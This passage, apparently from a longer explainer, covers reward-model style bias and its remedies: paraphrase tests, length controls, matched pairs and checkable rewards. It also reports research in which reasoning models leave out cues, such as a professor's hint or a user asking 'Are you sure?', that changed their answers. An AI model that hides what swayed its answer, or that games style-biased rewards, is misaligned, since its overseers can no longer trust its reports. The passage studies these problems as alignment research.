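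The comparison with forged images fails here because both answers usually come from the same source. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most RM-Bench pairs, and in Chua and Evans's experiment the same reasoning model wrote both responses. A perfect detector of machine-written text would therefore not help. A reward model could have no preference for machine text over human text and still favour wrong answers.

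### Preferences that survived paraphrasing

Personalized RewardBench offers some evidence against the idea that reward models respond mainly to surface style. It has 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions about the arts, lifestyle or society. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen answer in each pair to meet a list of the user's particular needs, and the rejected answer to avoid meeting them. On a scale of 1 to 5, human raters gave the chosen answers an average of 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting those needs and the rejected ones about 1.5. The averages for factual accuracy were much closer, at 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen answers and 4.6 to 4.7 for the rejected ones.

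Ma and colleagues had another language model rewrite every answer with different words and sentence structures but the same meaning. None of the six reward models' accuracy changed by more than 2.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error, so their preferences did not depend on exact wording.

This test is consistent with RM-Bench. The rewriting changed both answers in the same way, so it never gave the worse answer a stylistic advantage. Both answers were also fairly accurate, so the test did not measure whether a reward model favours style over correctness. A reward model could pass this test and still prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one.

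Ma and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to pick the chosen answer from style alone, using either the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" or basic measures such as length and punctuation. Each classifier averaged about 64% accuracy, and none exceeded 65%. They take this as evidence that style is not a reliable shortcut in the benchmark. But the classifiers' averages were higher than those of three of the six reward models in the paraphrase test, so style still carried useful information, even though the classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own answers.

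The reward models' accuracies before paraphrasing also differ from those in the paper's main results, which is another reason for caution. Skywork-V2-8B averages 62.0% before paraphrasing and 68.5% in the main results. That 6.5-point gap is three times the largest change from paraphrasing, so the test is better evidence that wording had no large effect than that it had no effect at all.

### Style controls and checkable rewards

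A style control separates the value of an answer from the value of its presentation. One way is to add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(answer 1 preferred) = sigmoid[r1 − r2 + c × (length 1 − length 2)]

The model estimates c, the effect of length, from people's choices. Developers then drop the length term and use only r as the reward. They can add similar terms for headings, lists or other formatting. RM-Bench takes its two style features, length and Markdown, from the style control of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbot answers.

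A perfect style control would give a reward model the same accuracy on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. Accuracy would rise on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, and fall on the easy ones, where the correct answer is. A developer who tested only on data in which better answers tend to be more polished would see accuracy fall, as with the matched detector in the worked example. The control also removes some deserved reward if people like longer answers because they contain more useful information.

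Penalising length directly to stop padding could also teach a model to leave out the influences on its answer, because the shorter response in Chua and Evans's pairs was usually the unfaithful one. Chua and Evans did not train a model with such a penalty, so the effect on a finished chatbot is an inference.

Training on matched pairs might avoid this drawback. Liu and colleagues made such pairs by inserting an error into an otherwise similar answer, which is the text equivalent of rebuilding a photograph as a matched fake. A reward model trained on these pairs would have little to learn from except the error. But they built the pairs for testing and did not measure how much training on them would help.

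Wang and colleagues replace the single score with a range of possible scores. Their reward model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a score, as a diffusion model does with an image. Repeating this many times gives a spread of scores, which tends to be wider or to have several peaks when people disagree about an answer. Developers can then use a cautious estimate from the lower part of the range, so that an answer with a high but uncertain score earns less reward. Wang and colleagues report that this improved the reward model's decisions. It should help less with a bias that nearly all raters share, because the model would then be confident in the wrong score.

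A checkable reward avoids learned preferences. In maths, a program compares the final answer with a known solution, and in code, it runs tests. Polish therefore does not raise a wrong answer's score. However, Wang and colleagues note that general conversation has no equivalent check and still depends on learned reward models.

Chua and Evans suggest that checkable rewards may also make reasoning more faithful. DeepSeek-R1, which learned mainly from such rewards, acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where that influence changed its answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model without that training. A checkable reward scores faithful and unfaithful responses the same if they reach the same answer, so it at least doesn't penalize the faithful one.

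However, the two models differ in more than their reward. R1's reasoning is much longer, which gives it more chances to mention a cue. A version of Llama trained only to imitate R1's written reasoning, with no reinforcement learning of its own, acknowledged the professor 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did. Training on examples of open reasoning can therefore produce much of the gain by itself.

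The gain also varies with the cue. R1 acknowledged the black square in 25% of cases and acknowledged an answer the researchers had inserted earlier in the conversation in 6%. When the user asked "Are you sure?" and R1 changed its answer, it never acknowledged that the question had influenced it.
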